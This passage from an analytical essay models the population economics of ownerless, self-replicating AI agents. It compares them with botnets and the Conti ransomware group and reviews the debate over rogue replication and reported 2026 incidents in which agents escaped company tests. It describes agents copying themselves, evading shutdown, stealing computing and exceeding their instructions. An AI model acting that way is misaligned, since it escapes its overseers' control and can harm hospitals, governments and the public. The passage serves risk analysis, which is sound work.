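Suppose, for example, that an agent costs $1,000 a month to run and earns $1,200, and that starting a new copy costs another $1,000. Each agent's monthly surplus of $200 pays for a fifth of a copy, so 100 agents can add 20 in a month. If providers and police shut down 10 percent of the agents each month, the population grows by 10 percent a month, but if they shut down 25 percent, it shrinks by 5 percent.

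In general, the monthly growth rate is

$$g = \frac{R - C}{K} - s$$

where $R$ is what an agent earns in a month, $C$ is what it costs to run, $K$ is the cost of starting a copy, and $s$ is the share of agents shut down.

| Share shut down each month | Monthly change | 100 agents after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +10% | 314 | 3,091 |
| 20% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | −5% | 54 | 16 |

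Small changes in income can greatly affect growth, because agents pay for copies only out of their surplus. If better fraud controls cut each agent's earnings from $1,200 to $1,050, shutting down 10 percent of agents a month would shrink the population by 5 percent a month. That one-eighth cut in income would have the same effect as shutting down two and a half times as many agents. Banks and payment companies might therefore do more than the police to limit the population.

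The example assumes that the authorities catch a fixed share of the agents. If they could instead shut down only 20 a month, however many there were, a population of 80 would die out and one of 120 would grow, much as small and large cartels do in the model of Mexico.

Defenders can sometimes remove most copies of an AI agent at once, while Mexican police have no comparable way to arrest most of a cartel. If a provider found a trait that all the copies shared and deleted 90 percent of them in a day, survivors growing at 10 percent a month would need about two years to return to their earlier number.

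Stolen computing would change the example most. With no rent to pay, the agents would be limited by how many vulnerable machines they could find and how quickly the owners took them back. They could spread in days instead of years, but would slow down as they ran out of easy targets.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real ownerless agent. The $200 surplus is the most doubtful, because it assumes an agent can keep making a 20 percent profit while hiding from its customers, its landlord and the police.

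### Botnets and Conti

The nearest precedents come from crime that people run online, such as botnets. A botnet is a network of malware-infected computers that its operators control remotely. Botnets use other people's machines as a haven and gain members by infecting more of them.

The Conficker program began spreading in late 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. In February 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers began blocking the web addresses through which it received orders. Its makers still used it briefly that April to send spam and sell fake antivirus software. Copies kept spreading for years with hardly anyone directing them, which makes Conficker about as close to an ownerless population as the internet has seen. It remained a nuisance because it could only repeat what its makers had programmed. An AI agent could look for new ways to spread and earn money, so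 Conficker's history is weaker evidence that ownerless agents would remain a nuisance than that ordinary malware would.

Other botnets have caused serious disruption without leading to anything larger. In October 2016 attackers used Mirai, a botnet of hacked cameras and routers, to cut off access to Twitter, Netflix and many other sites for much of a day. The three men who wrote Mirai pleaded guilty the following year. Police in several countries took down Emotet, another large botnet, in January 2021, but it was back by November. Botnet operators mostly want to make money quietly, and highly visible attacks attract investigators.

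Conti was a Russian-speaking ransomware group, which locked victims' files and demanded payment to release them. It had dozens of salaried staff, some of whom apparently didn't know they were working for criminals. In April 2022 it attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies. Tax and customs systems were down for weeks, and importers had to go back to paper forms. Conti demanded $10 million, raised this to $20 million, and announced that it meant to overthrow the government.

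President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office. Costa Rica refused to pay, and Conti shut down within weeks. Its members moved to other ransomware groups, one of which may have been behind an attack on the country's public health system at the end of May.

Conti disrupted Costa Rica's government but didn't gain any of the powers that would have made it a threat to the state. It held no territory, chose no officials and changed no laws, and it lost its leverage as Costa Rica rebuilt its systems. This is only one case, though, and a group that could break systems faster than a government could repair them would be in a much stronger position.

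Conti also depended on people and on a country that tolerated them. Russia seldom prosecutes cybercriminals who attack only foreigners. After Conti declared its support for the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, somebody leaked tens of thousands of its internal messages, and the United States later offered up to $10 million for information about its leaders. Ownerless agents would have no angry colleague to leak their messages and no leader to arrest, but they would also have no government to protect them unless one found them useful. That government would probably want control of the agents in return, which would make it their owner.

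### How seriously to take the danger

In 2024 METR described the danger of "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade attempts to shut them down, but it decided to give this lower priority than other dangers. AI companies have also lowered its priority. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant list of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release.

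Some AI safety researchers think this is a serious mistake. They argue that once an agent can earn more than its computing costs, it can multiply, and a single surviving copy is enough to start again. If anyone can download the model, deleting every copy may be impossible. The copies that survive each shutdown would also tend to be the ones best at avoiding it, so the population could become harder to remove without anyone designing it to. On this view, there may be a point after which governments cannot regain control.

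Sceptics reply that such agents would remain marginal. To stay dangerous, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with a tiny fraction of the computing, while evading everyone hunting them. Agents that spent millions of dollars a month would be about as conspicuous as a large criminal organisation. The sceptics worry more about the agents that companies deliberately assign to sensitive tasks. Bollinger and colleagues also prioritise this danger in the near term, because an agent inside an institution could exceed its instructions without escaping. The Sicilian Mafia, which worked through the state's own politicians, resembles that danger more closely than the FARC does.

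A third group of researchers accepts most of this reply but doubts that governments could remove every agent. They point out that insurgencies and hacker networks have often survived determined efforts to destroy them, and that agents could split into hundreds of separate cells.

Cosa Nostra and the FARC's dissidents show how long a weakened organisation can last, but most of Mexico's 150 cartels have lasted without troubling the federal government. So the evidence makes it plausible that ownerless agents could become a permanent nuisance, like spam or Conficker. It gives much less support to the idea that they would go on to threaten a state, at least while the companies with the strongest models keep control of those models.

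Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is less confident about that control. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months (between March and September 2027). He said a network of AI bots could cause billions of dollars in damage and cited the Hugging Face attack.

A takeover that fast could not depend on agents earning money to rent computing, since a population growing by 10 percent a month takes two years to increase tenfold. The agents would have to steal computing on a huge scale. They could still belong to a company when the takeover began, for example as agents in one of its own tests.

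One reason to take Amodei seriously is that he knows what his company's unreleased models can do. Hughes and colleagues suggest some caution, because frightening predictions also make AI companies look powerful and help them attract investors. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. Conti's record partly supports him, because people have been behind the worst digital attacks on states so far.

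Other critics blame the summer's incidents on negligence. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's test environments had extremely lax security and that the agents did what their training had rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, also called the Hugging Face attack negligence. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it shifts attention from the company to the software. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between security experts and the AI safety researchers who see a crisis in how models behave.

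The critics are largely right that negligence was the cause. OpenAI admitted that it ran the agents without the safeguards it uses for its public products and that it missed early signs of trouble. But negligence as the cause does not rule out something worse happening. Smuggled phones and overcrowded cells allowed the PCC to organise, and it still became dangerous. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and isolated its tests more securely, but those changes will not protect a hospital from an agent that escapes from another company's test.
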